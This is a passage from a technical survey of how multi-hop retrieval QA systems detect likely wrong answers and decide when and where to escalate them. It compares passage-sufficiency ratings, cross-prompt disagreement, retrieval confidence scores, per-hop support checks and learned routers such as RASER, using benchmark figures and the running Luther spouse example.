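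If answer-based signals miss the missing evidence, the system can ask the model to rate the passages instead. Lathkar's version gave the model the question and the retrieved passages and asked for a number from 0 to 1 for "how well do these passages support answering the question?" It did this only if the wording-based confidence score was below 0.85. About three quarters of questions met that condition, so the rating added an average of 0.75 calls per question. The system then blended the two scores and escalated if the result was below 0.65.

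The rating worked best on Natural Questions, where the usual failure is that no passage contains the needed fact. On HotpotQA bridge questions, it helped little or slightly hurt, because passages that lack only the link still get high ratings. On MuSiQue, Lathkar reports that it helped with two hops but not with three or four. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it helped with comparison questions but failed on questions that follow a path from one entity to the next.

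Even where it helped, the effect on final answers was small:

| Average F1 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating by wording alone | 0.101 | 0.421 | 0.112 | 0.255 |
| Adding the rating | 0.110 | 0.417 | 0.117 | 0.255 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the rating predicted which questions needed escalation with an AUC of 0.495. The wording score had an AUC of 0.478, and a classifier using only features of the question, such as its number of named entities, had 0.537. With 1,800 questions, the standard error is about 0.014, so the rating was no better than chance.

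This doesn't quite show that the model can't judge its passages, because when it correctly gave them a low rating, that still counted as a mistake if the graph system did no better.

Joren and colleagues' rater suggests that a stricter instruction changes the outcome. They define the context as sufficient if the passages contain enough information for a plausible answer. The model may combine facts from several passages but may not add a connection that the passages don't support. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, passages that say only that his mother was born in New York are insufficient. They become sufficient if they also say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

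Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases when the prompt included one worked example, and to 87% without it. The cases came from four question sets, none of them HotpotQA or MuSiQue, so accuracy on long chains could be quite different.

On MuSiQue, the rater rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, although the benchmark's passages should contain the whole reasoning chain. Either many of those passages leave a link implicit or the rater is too strict. A router using this rater would miss fewer cases of missing evidence than one using Lathkar's rating, but it would also escalate many questions whose passages a person would accept.

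The models in the study still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. At some coverage levels on HotpotQA, this raised accuracy among kept answers by over 10 points for Gemma 2 27B and over 5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted combination gave the label no weight. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy there, 18.4%. Another possible reason is that the cheaper rater used in this experiment read the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and accepted the context only if a single chunk was sufficient, so it would reject context that split a chain's two facts between chunks.

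Even a perfect sufficiency check can accept passages about the wrong entity when two entities share a name. Passages count as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, whether or not it is the right one, so complete passages about the wrong "III" would pass.

### Comparing differently structured prompts

Sampling the same prompt again often repeats the same mistake. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, changed the structure of the prompt instead. They tested nine models on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six benchmarks, with no retrieval, using three prompts:

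- The direct prompt contains only the question.
- The assisted prompt adds the full list of sub-questions, and the model answers them all in one reply.
- The step-by-step version asks each sub-question in a separate call and inserts earlier answers into later ones. The model never sees the original question.

For the Luther question, the sub-questions would be "Who wrote *Young Man Luther*?" and "Who was the spouse of [answer 1]?" If the direct answer is Katharina von Bora and the step-by-step answer is Joan Erikson, the disagreement flags an error.

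Madhwal and colleagues compared this flag with the simpler method of asking the model "Are you sure?" These are the AUCs for detecting wrong direct answers:

| Model and questions | "Are you sure?" | Direct against assisted | Direct against step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
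| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B, MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The published figures imply that disagreement between the direct and assisted prompts flagged about 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on MuSiQue and missed about 40%. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it leaves alone. GPT-5.1's right answers were 5.3 times as common where the two prompts agreed as where they disagreed, so the flag left 5.3/6.3, or 84%, of them alone. With an AUC of 0.72, the share of wrong answers flagged is therefore about 2 × 0.72 − 0.84, or 60%.

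GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% of these questions correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would keep about 453 right ones and 184 wrong ones, so the error rate among kept answers would be 29%, down from 46% without flagging. A similar calculation suggests that asking "Are you sure?" caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers, though it flagged hardly any right ones.

The model repeated the remaining 184 wrong answers under both prompts. GPT-5.1 made more of these errors on CRAG, where "Are you sure?" worked better. Flagging every answer that either method flagged raised the AUC on CRAG to 0.81.

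| Method | Model calls | Tokens relative to one direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 1.26 |
| Direct against assisted | 4 | 5.64 |
| Direct against step-by-step | 6.4 | 5.89 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 8 | 6.51 |

Majority voting over repeated samples required the most compute, and it missed so many errors that Madhwal and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

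When two answers disagree, the system should escalate the question rather than swap one answer for the other, because both answers were wrong in 67% of the disagreements analysed in the strongest models.

Two things could weaken the method in a retrieval system. Madhwal and colleagues checked every list of sub-questions by hand, while a live system has to generate its own, though they found that a 70-billion-parameter model could usually write acceptable ones. They also tested the method without passages in the prompt. Ten passages about Luther's family could lead every version of the prompt to the same wrong author. Running the step-by-step version without the passages may work better, because the model might then recall Erikson, but they didn't test that.

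### Scores from the search itself

Bacellar's retrieval confidence score ignores the answer completely. It estimates the chance that the search found every needed passage, using nine features:

| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| First search | highest similarity score; gap between the top two; mean of the top three; entropy of the scores; highest score divided by the mean of the top 50 ("lift") |
| Follow-up searches | highest score; gap between the top two; entropy of the scores |
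| Question | number of words |

A logistic model combines them. With the standardised features in a vector φ, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the score is

$$
s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \varphi + b)}} .
$$

Bacellar fitted the weights on 486 MuSiQue questions with known supporting passages and tested the score on another 514. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond and no model call. The system it was attached to needs more computation, because it runs three follow-up queries built from the first results and then has a language model choose the final five passages. A system that searches only once has to drop the three follow-up features.

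This table gives the share of kept MuSiQue questions with at least one needed passage missing:

| Share of questions kept | All nine features | Lift alone | Entropy of the first search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 70% | 24.9% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 23.3% | 26.9% |

At half coverage, using the full score, the system would escalate about 150 of the 203 incomplete retrievals and keep about 53. Lift alone did nearly as well, with about 60 kept.

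Entropy of the first search did much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Bacellar reports the share of complete retrievals among kept questions, averaged over all coverage levels. It was 0.841 for a random score, 0.849 for entropy and 0.947 for the full score. In many of the failures, the first search found one needed passage with a clear lead over the rest, so its entropy was low. The follow-up query was weak and missed the other passage, which only a feature of the follow-up search can reflect.

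A rule that just favored short questions also reached 0.947. That dataset's questions come from templates, so length may mostly indicate which template produced a question. On MuSiQue, length was the most useful of the nine features, while on the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, the mean of the top three scores mattered most. Operators should therefore refit the weights on their own questions instead of copying them.

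With a plain single search on MuSiQue, the same summary measure was 0.556, compared with 0.366 for a random score. The improvement is nearly as large as in the system with follow-up searches (0.790 against 0.576), but many more of the kept questions have incomplete retrievals.

Bacellar calls the share of kept questions with incomplete retrieval the "confident-wrong-answer rate". This name is misleading because the score predicts whether retrieval is complete, not whether the answer is correct. As a made-up example, suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly when a passage is missing and 80% when none is. Keeping the half of the MuSiQue questions with the best scores would cut the share with incomplete retrieval by 48%, but the share answered wrongly would fall only from 32% to 26%.

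The score could also miss the Luther error. The first search finds close matches for "Luther" and "spouse", and a follow-up query about Martin Luther's marriage would find very close matches too. None of the features measures whether the system has followed the right person.

### Checking each hop for a supporting passage

A per-hop support check looks directly for the missing fact. The system splits the question into hops, records the answer to each, combines each hop and its answer into a statement, and searches for a passage that supports it. In the Luther example, a passage supports "Martin Luther was married to Katharina von Bora", but none supports "Martin Luther wrote *Young Man Luther*".

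Elchafei and colleagues compute such a score with an entailment model. For the answer to a sub-question and a passage, it is the probability that the passage implies the answer minus the probability that it contradicts it. They take the highest score across the passages. A router also needs a rule for combining the hops, and the lowest score is the safest choice:

$$
S = \min_{\text{hops } h} \; \max_{\text{passages } j} \; \text{support}(a_h, d_j),
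$$

where $a_h$ is the answer at hop *h* and $d_j$ is a passage. With a support of 0 for the author and 1 for the marriage, *S* is 0. The average would be 0.5, which hides the gap.

With two hops and ten passages, the check needs 20 runs of a small entailment model. The system also needs a model call to split the question, and another if the first pass didn't record its intermediate answers.

The check can raise false alarms. In one of Elchafei and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which later Heisman Trophy winner had played for Oklahoma in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, and it correctly answered Billy Vessels. The search found passages with similarities of up to 0.82, but the support score was 0.00 for Vessels having played in the game and 0.10 for his having won the trophy. A strict rule would escalate this correct answer. Such escalations could be common, because models often fill gaps correctly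 from memory.

The example also has an advantage over a live system because Elchafei and colleagues wrote the HotpotQA sub-questions from the benchmark's supporting sentences. A live system can't write one of those sub-questions, "Did Billy Vessels win the Heisman Trophy?", before it has the answer.

Support checks miss errors when a passage appears to support the wrong bridge entity, such as a passage about a different person with the same name. The checker can also accept a plausible answer without real support, as HyperProve's language-model check did with Francis J. Banfield.

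The best quantitative evidence for support checks comes from single-hop questions. Soudani and colleagues multiplied each uncertainty score by a factor that depended mostly on how well the passages supported the answer, which they measured with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model. The factor was 0.2 for a fully supported answer that matched the answer the model gave without passages, and 1.2 for an answer with no support.

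| AUC of semantic entropy (Llama 2) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| With the support factor | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

That is a gain of six to nine points from one small model. For a chain, the checker would have to test every hop, not just the final statement.

### Comparing the signals

The retrieval score is the easiest signal to add, since it requires almost no extra computation and doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. Cross-prompt disagreement has the best measured results for detecting wrong multi-hop answers, but it uses nearly six times as many tokens as a direct answer, and those results come from tests without retrieval. A per-hop support check tests for the missing bridge most directly, but there is little evidence for it on multi-hop questions. Signals that fail in different ways may work better together,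 which is a reason to combine them in a trained router.

| Signal | Failure it can detect | Failure it misses | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | hesitation over the answer's words | a fluent last hop from a wrong bridge | none, if the model returns probabilities |
| Stated confidence | doubt that the model can report | an error the model believes | a few tokens, or one call |
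| Agreement among samples | guesses that vary | a falsehood repeated in every sample | about 3 to 10 calls |
| Rating of the passages | a fact or value that no passage contains | relevant passages without the link; the wrong entity | up to one call |
| Agreement between prompts | answers that change with the structure of the prompt | the same false belief under every prompt | 3 to 5 calls |
| Retrieval confidence score | weak or scattered search results | strong matches for the wrong entity; misuse of complete evidence | under a millisecond, plus any follow-up searches |
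| Per-hop support check | a hop that no passage supports | a passage that seems to support the wrong bridge | one or two calls, plus about 20 small-model checks |

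## Choosing what to escalate to

Detecting a wrong answer helps only if the next system can repair it. Given the same ten passages about the Luther family, a stronger model may be able to name the author of *Young Man Luther* from its training data, or it may decline to answer because no passage names the author. Otherwise it has to guess, and if it also guesses "Katharina von Bora", escalation has added a second model call without fixing the error.

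The best escalation therefore depends on why the first pass failed:

| Escalate to | Can repair | Is unlikely to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model with the same passages | a misread passage; a gap that the model can fill from memory | a fact missing from both the passages and the model's memory |
| A stronger model that searches again | a poor first query; a missing bridge or value | a fact that isn't in the collection |
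| A search for proposed bridge entities | one missing link, if the model can name it | a chain whose bridge the model gets wrong |
| Repeated searches | a chain in which each query depends on the last result | an early wrong turn that later queries repeat |
| A graph index | a link between things that the documents name | a link that nobody extracted; two things merged under one name |
| Another collection | a value missing from the first collection | a misread passage |
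| A refusal | nothing, but the user doesn't get a false answer | |
| A person | an ambiguous question; a mix-up of names | a fact that the person can't look up either |

A router seldom knows the cause of a failure, so it also matters how often each escalation works over a whole set of questions.

### How many questions are recoverable

Li and colleagues measured this for six models on the three multi-hop benchmarks. They ran the first pass on every question, then PRUNE, IRCoT and a simplified version of Self-Ask, which splits the question into sub-questions and answers them in order. A question counted as a clear gain if the best of the three methods raised F1 by at least 0.1.

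| Model | First pass right | No method helped | Small or unclear gain | Clear gain | Clear gains among questions not already right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% | 14% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 31B | 48% | 19% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 119B | 37% | 20% | 9% | 34% | 54% |
| Phi-4-mini | 31% | 25% | 15% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 27% | 8% | 38% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 26% | 12% | 37% | 49% |

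For every model, at least half of the questions were either answered correctly on the first pass or not answered correctly by any of the three methods, so escalating them wastes money. Even a router that detected every wrong answer would waste many escalations, because deeper retrieval clearly improved the answers to only 30% to 54% of the questions that the first pass hadn't got right.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they count the best of three attempts at each question, chosen after the fact. A real system must choose one method in advance, and some questions will have improved by luck. PRUNE alone helped on only 9% to 16% of questions.

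The figures also depend on the methods tested. A question whose answer none of the three could correct may be easy for a stronger model or with a different index, so "unrecoverable" is relative to the available escalations.

### Why weaker models gain more

The average F1 scores on MuSiQue show which models benefit from deeper retrieval:

| Model | First pass | PRUNE | IRCoT | Self-Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
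| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| Gemma 3 31B | 0.393 | 0.503 | 0.577 | 0.360 |
| Mistral Small 119B | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.499 | 0.380 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.331 | 0.353 | 0.372 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.236 | 0.264 | 0.376 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.223 | 0.256 | 0.354 | 0.292 |

IRCoT raised Llama 3.1's score by 0.14 and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.03. Li and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-120B was answering many questions from memory, which would leave less for retrieval to add. To test this, they replaced the right answer in the passages for 200 MuSiQue questions with a plausible wrong one and ran the first pass again.

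| What the model did | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original right answer | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Gave the planted wrong answer | 67% | 52% | 41% |
| Declined | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Gave another answer | 12% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-OSS-120B often answered correctly regardless of what the passages stated, so it had already answered many questions that Llama could answer only after a better search.

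Memory can account for a small gain from IRCoT but not for a loss, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The extra passages may have distracted GPT-OSS-120B, or the loop may have led it to a wrong bridge. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern either, since Mistral Small has 119 billion parameters and gained more from IRCoT than any other model.

These benchmarks are built on Wikipedia, which every model has probably seen in training. A strong model can't rely on memory as much when it searches a company's private files, so it may benefit from deeper retrieval as much as a weak one. This table therefore doesn't show that using a strong model makes escalation to a better search unnecessary.

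### One extra search or several

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a single extra round of searching was enough. The question was which province borders the one containing Lago District. The first search found that Lago District is in Niassa Province, but no passage named Niassa's neighbours. PRUNE proposed Niassa as the bridge, searched for it and found the answer, Cabo Delgado.

The other question is when the conqueror who ended the Achaemenid Empire in 330 BC died. The first passages covered the right period but didn't mention Alexander the Great. PRUNE failed on this question. IRCoT extracted Alexander's name in its first round, added it to the query, searched again, and found 323 BC. It also used slightly fewer tokens than PRUNE (4,138 versus 4,306).

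Escalating a confident error to PRUNE could leave the wrong bridge with more apparent support than it had before. Before answering, PRUNE checks that a proposed bridge brings in some new passages and that at least 5% of them mention it. "Martin Luther" could pass this check easily, because it doesn't test whether he wrote the book. The final prompt then tells the model to treat the surviving bridges as authoritative.

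### The case for iterative retrieval, and the case against it

The strongest results for repeated searching come from chemistry. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on 1,186 questions with one to four hops. The models answered without passages, then with exactly the passages they needed, and then in a loop where they wrote their own queries for up to five searches. After each search, the model wrote a partial answer and decided whether to continue.

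Average accuracy was 37.2% without passages, 69.1% with the right passages and 80.9% with the loop. It is surprising that searching for the evidence worked better than receiving all of it at once, but much of the difference came from room to reason. Some models had answered in about ten tokens when they had the right passages. For three models, the researchers added a condition with the same passages and an instruction to reason step by step:

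| Model | Right passages | Right passages, with reasoning | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

That leaves the loop three to four points ahead, which is still a good result because it had to find its own passages.

The same study also shows how such loops fail. On questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the searches touched on every hop and 49.2% when they missed at least one. Runs that stopped too early, with fewer searches than hops and too little evidence, were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 74.2% for runs that stopped at a sensible point. Stopping early is much like the failure of low-confidence routing, because the model treats its evidence as sufficient and keeps an answer that it should have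 checked. On the longer chains, this problem was worst in GPT-5.

More searching doesn't help a model that misuses what it has found. In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the loop had retrieved the evidence for the right answer at some point, but the model named something else, combined several candidates or was too vague. Searching also led models to wrong answers on an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without any passages, and on 14.1% for Mistral Large.

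Other results for iteration depend heavily on the set-up. In Li and colleagues' tests, IRCoT beat the first pass in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Lathkar's version, which ran two search steps, had almost the same average as a single search, but the average hides large changes:

| F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 0.392 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.233 |
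| Two-step IRCoT | 0.260 | 0.060 | 0.222 | 0.227 |

Iteration helped on the single-hop questions and hurt on HotpotQA. Lathkar blames the small index, of about 5,000 to 7,000 passages per benchmark, in which a second search kept finding the same text. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 0.13. Another possible cause is that the smaller Claude Haiku wrote the intermediate steps and Claude Sonnet wrote only the final answer.

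These results favour iteration for long chains, provided that a capable model writes the queries and the system checks, without relying on the model's own confidence, that every hop is covered. The newest models tested date from 2025 or early 2026, so current models may be better at deciding when to stop.

### A graph index, and the question sent to it

Lathkar's graph system, which follows links extracted in advance, averaged 0.472 F1 over the four benchmarks, compared with 0.195 for the first pass. Choosing the better of the two answers for every question would have given 0.493. So the only reason not to use the graph system for every question was its cost, which Lathkar puts at about five times that of the first pass.

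This comparison probably overstates the benefit of graphs. The first pass was unusually weak, scoring 0.083 on MuSiQue, where the weakest first pass in Li and colleagues' tests scored 0.223. The graph system also scored 0.242 against 0.070 on single-hop questions, which have no missing bridge for a graph to supply, so some of its advantage must come from something else, such as the additional text in its prompt. Someone also has to build the graph, and it can't contain links that the extraction step missed.

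The system's first design lost most of this advantage by asking the wrong question. When an answer looked uncertain, a model wrote a single sub-question based on it, looked that up in the graph and used the result to write a new answer. Lathkar compared this with giving the graph system the original question, using the same routing decisions:

| What happened to escalated questions | Average F1 |
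|---|---|
| Nothing (first pass only) | 0.195 |
| Graph lookup with an extracted sub-question | 0.222 |
| Graph system with the full original question | 0.385 |

Both escalations covered 72% of questions. The sub-question captured only about a seventh of the gain available from the full question.

A sub-question based on a wrong answer can carry the mistake forward. After wrongly answering "Katharina von Bora", a model might ask when she married Martin Luther. The graph could contain the answer to that question without the search reaching Erikson. The original question still contains the book's title, so a search can start again from there. Lathkar's test changed the final answering step as well as the question, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

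Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. PRUNE and IRCoT both include the original question in the final prompt, whereas their version of Self-Ask returns the answer to the last sub-question. Self-Ask scored lower than IRCoT in 16 of 18 combinations, and lower than the first pass for five of six models on HotpotQA. Sub-questions can help find evidence, but the final prompt should include the original question.

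Better wording can't make up for poor routing, though. Escalating a random 72% of questions would have scored about 0.395, slightly above the confidence rule's 0.385.

### A stronger model with the same passages

Because Li and colleagues used the same search for every model, their results allow a rough comparison between a better model and a better search:

| F1 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
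|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first pass | 0.236 | 0.307 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IRCoT | 0.376 | 0.532 | 0.676 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first pass | 0.488 | 0.754 | 0.777 |

Changing the model helped more than searching again with the small one on all three benchmarks. The two models answered samples of different sizes, which makes small differences unreliable, but the differences here are large. Some of the advantage comes from memorized Wikipedia content, which wouldn't help with private documents. A larger model also isn't always better. Mistral Small 119B scored 0.283 on MuSiQue on its first pass, well below Llama 3.1 8B with IRCoT.

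Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, tested a cascade between models on 500 HotpotQA questions. The first model was Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They seem to have worked without retrieved passages, since Jourlin lists retrieval as future work. The rule was as follows:

1. Phi-4 answers five times, with some randomness. Agreement is the share of the five answers that match the most common one.
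2. If agreement is at least 0.8, the system keeps that answer.
3. If agreement is from 0.4 up to 0.8, GPT-OSS-20B answers five times and its most common answer replaces Phi-4's.
4. If agreement is below 0.4, meaning that all five answers differ, the system marks the question as uncertain.

The reported accuracy appears to use GPT-OSS-20B's answer for the uncertain questions too, which brings the share escalated to 45.4%.

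| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 alone, five samples | 49.6% |
| Random escalation of about 45% | 52.4% |
| Escalation by agreement | 55.2% |
| The better of the two models on every question | 58.8% |

Half of the 5.6-point gain over Phi-4 came from using GPT-OSS-20B more, and the other half came from using agreement to choose which questions to escalate. Jourlin reports that the cascade closed 61% of the gap between Phi-4 alone and the ceiling. It closed 44% of the gap between random escalation and the ceiling.

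The random baseline also implies how accurate GPT-OSS-20B was by itself. If escalating 45.4% of questions at random gives 52.4%, then

$$
a_{\text{big}} = \frac{0.524 - 0.546 \times 0.496}{0.454} \approx 0.558 .
$$

GPT-OSS-20B would have scored about 55.8% if it had answered every question, slightly more than the cascade. The cascade didn't save much work either, because it needed five Phi-4 answers for every question and five more from GPT-OSS-20B for nearly half the questions.

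Results at different thresholds show where the repairs came from:

| Phi-4's most common answer | Questions | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One of five (all different) | 59 | 9 |
| Two of five | 90 | 15 |
| Three of five | 78 | 4 |

The first two groups gained about one right answer for every six escalations, and the third gained one for every 20. An operator with a tight budget could skip escalating the third group and lose very few right answers.

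A fallback can also be worse than the first model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained to read clinical trials answered 92.7% of 1,218 questions correctly, while Gemma 4 31B, which had no training on the task, answered 87.5% correctly. The larger model was right on 37 questions that the smaller one got wrong, but wrong on 100 that the smaller one got right.

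Escalating the least confident 10% raised accuracy to 93.4%, but escalating 20% lowered it to 91.7%. Even on those 243 low-confidence questions, the small model was right 179 times and the larger one 167 times. The task involves choosing among three outcomes and has no bridge facts, but the operator of any specialised first-pass model still has to measure the fallback's accuracy on the escalated questions rather than assume that a larger model will do better.

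### When both models make the same mistake

A fallback adds accuracy only where the first model is wrong and the fallback is right. In Jourlin's figures, Phi-4 got 252 of the 500 questions wrong, and GPT-OSS-20B got 206 of those (82%) wrong too, so escalating to it could have corrected at most 46. If the two models' errors had been independent, GPT-OSS-20B would have missed about 44% of the questions Phi-4 got wrong.

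Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for all models, but models also tend to give the *same* wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Escalating to a larger model from the same company is convenient, but it may therefore be a poor way to catch the smaller model's errors.

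Polling many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably identify which one.

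The most worrying evidence for a router concerns high-confidence errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the 84 most confident errors that JEV made when grading texts on scales, 12 from each of seven test sets, with the answers of three language models. The language models gave the same wrong grade as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier of the same kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

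More expensive models from the same three vendors still repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. With the cheaper fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. Raising the first stage's confidence threshold to catch more errors would have achieved little, because the fallback mostly repeated them. Lowering it would have saved money but caught fewer errors.

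Only part of this carries over to multi-hop questions, mainly because the labels for grading tasks are more open to dispute. On the test sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable grades. There is less room for disagreement about a multi-hop answer such as the date of a birth or a battle. Two judges can also easily choose the same wrong grade because they have only a few to pick from, while an open question has many more possible wrong answers. This second difference matters less, since a different wrong answer is no better for the user.

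The judging results apply most closely to a fallback where a stronger model reads the same passages. The judges all read the same text, just as both models would read the same ten passages about Luther's family. A fallback that searches again retrieves new text, so the judging results are only weak evidence against it. That is a good reason to run a new search before trying a larger model, or to do both together, when a missing bridge is suspected.

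### When no system can repair the answer

Some questions will defeat every available escalation. Jourlin gave eight models 181 HotpotQA questions that a smaller fine-tuned model had repeatedly got wrong, and all eight failed on 124 of them. The failures had different causes:

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| An obscure fact that the models didn't know | 64 |
| A date or quantity | 32 |
| A different form of a partly matching answer | 18 |
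| The right kind of thing, but the wrong one | 10 |

Another model of the same kind is unlikely to help with the first two groups, but a search might. The third group includes answers such as "NBC" where the reference was "National Broadcasting Company", so some of those questions needed a fairer marking rule rather than escalation.

If the second attempt also lacks evidence for one of the hops, the system should decline to answer and name the missing fact. It shouldn't return the first-pass answer, which it already flagged as unreliable. Escalating to a person is worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences or when the question itself is unclear. For example, a person can ask the user which castrated grand vizier they mean, which a search can't determine.

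## Building a router that predicts the gain from escalating

Low confidence is a reason to escalate only if escalation is likely to help, and even a confident answer is worth escalating if a better search could correct it. A router can handle both cases by predicting how much each question would gain from escalation.

Jitkrittum and colleagues' best rule uses this quantity, escalating when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost. Moslem and Kelleher describe a similar finding from machine translation. The paper on RouteLMT, a router that decides whether a sentence needs a large translation model, identifies the large model's improvement over the small one as the best routing signal.

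### Collecting the labels

Training such a router takes five steps:

1. Run both the first pass and the escalation on a random sample of real questions, as in the test for inverted confidence.
2. Score both answers and subtract. If F1 rises from 0.2 to 1, the gain is 0.8. If escalation spoils a right answer, the gain is negative.
3. Record whatever the system already has after the first pass, such as the search scores and the length of the answer.
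4. Train a small classifier to predict from these features whether the gain is large enough to matter, or a regression model to predict its size.
5. Choose the operating point on questions that the model did not see in training, and measure the final result on another set.

Ordinary logs can't replace the first step, because they contain an escalated answer only where the old rule escalated. Under low-confidence routing, they don't show what escalation would have done for confident errors. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that learns from logs with one answer per question and corrects for how the old system chose. This correction still needs some escalated examples of every kind, so an operator should also escalate a small random share of confident answers.

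### RASER's features and rules

RASER, Li and colleagues' router, uses six features. None needs another model call.

| Feature | What it measures | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | similarity of the top passage minus that of the fifth | 0.38 |
| Top score | similarity of the top passage to the question | 0.35 |
| Confidence | a rule-based score from the first pass and the question type | 0.12 |
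| Answer length | number of words | 0.12 |
| Bridge cues | whether the question matches patterns such as "X of the Y of Z" | 0.02 |
| Question type | entity, date, yes/no, count or other | 0.01 |

Importance is how much the trained classifier relies on each feature, and the six values add up to 1. The two search scores account for 0.73 of the total.

There are two versions. RASER-2 chooses between keeping the first answer and running PRUNE, the single extra search for proposed bridge entities. Its training label is

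$$
y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_1(\text{PRUNE}) - F_1(\text{first pass}) > 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The classifier consists of 100 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It estimates the probability that *y* is 1, and RASER-2 escalates if the estimate is at least 0.20. A low threshold makes sense because PRUNE clearly helps on only 9% to 16% of questions, so few estimates would reach 0.5.

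The label is 0 both when PRUNE changes nothing and when it makes a right answer wrong, so the classifier can't learn specifically to avoid harm. The label is also the same for a gain of 0.15 as for a gain of 1.

RASER-3 adds IRCoT, the repeated search, as a third route and predicts the F1 of each. It then picks the route *r* with the highest value of

$$
\hat f_r - \lambda \bar c_r ,
$$

where $\hat f_r$ is the predicted F1, $\bar c_r$ is the route's average token use, and λ is the price of a token in F1. At λ = 0.0001, an extra 1,000 tokens have to raise predicted F1 by 0.1 to be worth spending. This rule does take harm into account, because a route that often spoils right answers gets a lower predicted F1.

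Operators don't have to choose λ directly. Li and colleagues set a spending limit, 60% of what IRCoT would use on every question, and derive λ from the training data for each model and benchmark. The natural choice is the smallest λ that keeps spending within the limit. (They write "largest", but the largest λ would never escalate anything.)

### The Luther question in both versions

For the question about the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author, the first pass returned "I don't know", with a confidence of 0, an answer length of three words and a score gap of 0.1142. RASER-2 estimated a 0.5128 probability that PRUNE would help, well above 0.20, so it ran PRUNE and got the right answer, Joan Erikson.

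RASER-3 made the same choice by a different calculation, with λ at 0.0001:

| Route | Predicted F1 | Average tokens | Token penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | −0.04 | 1,222 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| PRUNE | 0.33 | 3,819 | 0.38 | **−0.05** |
| IRCoT | 0.36 | 4,315 | 0.43 | −0.07 |

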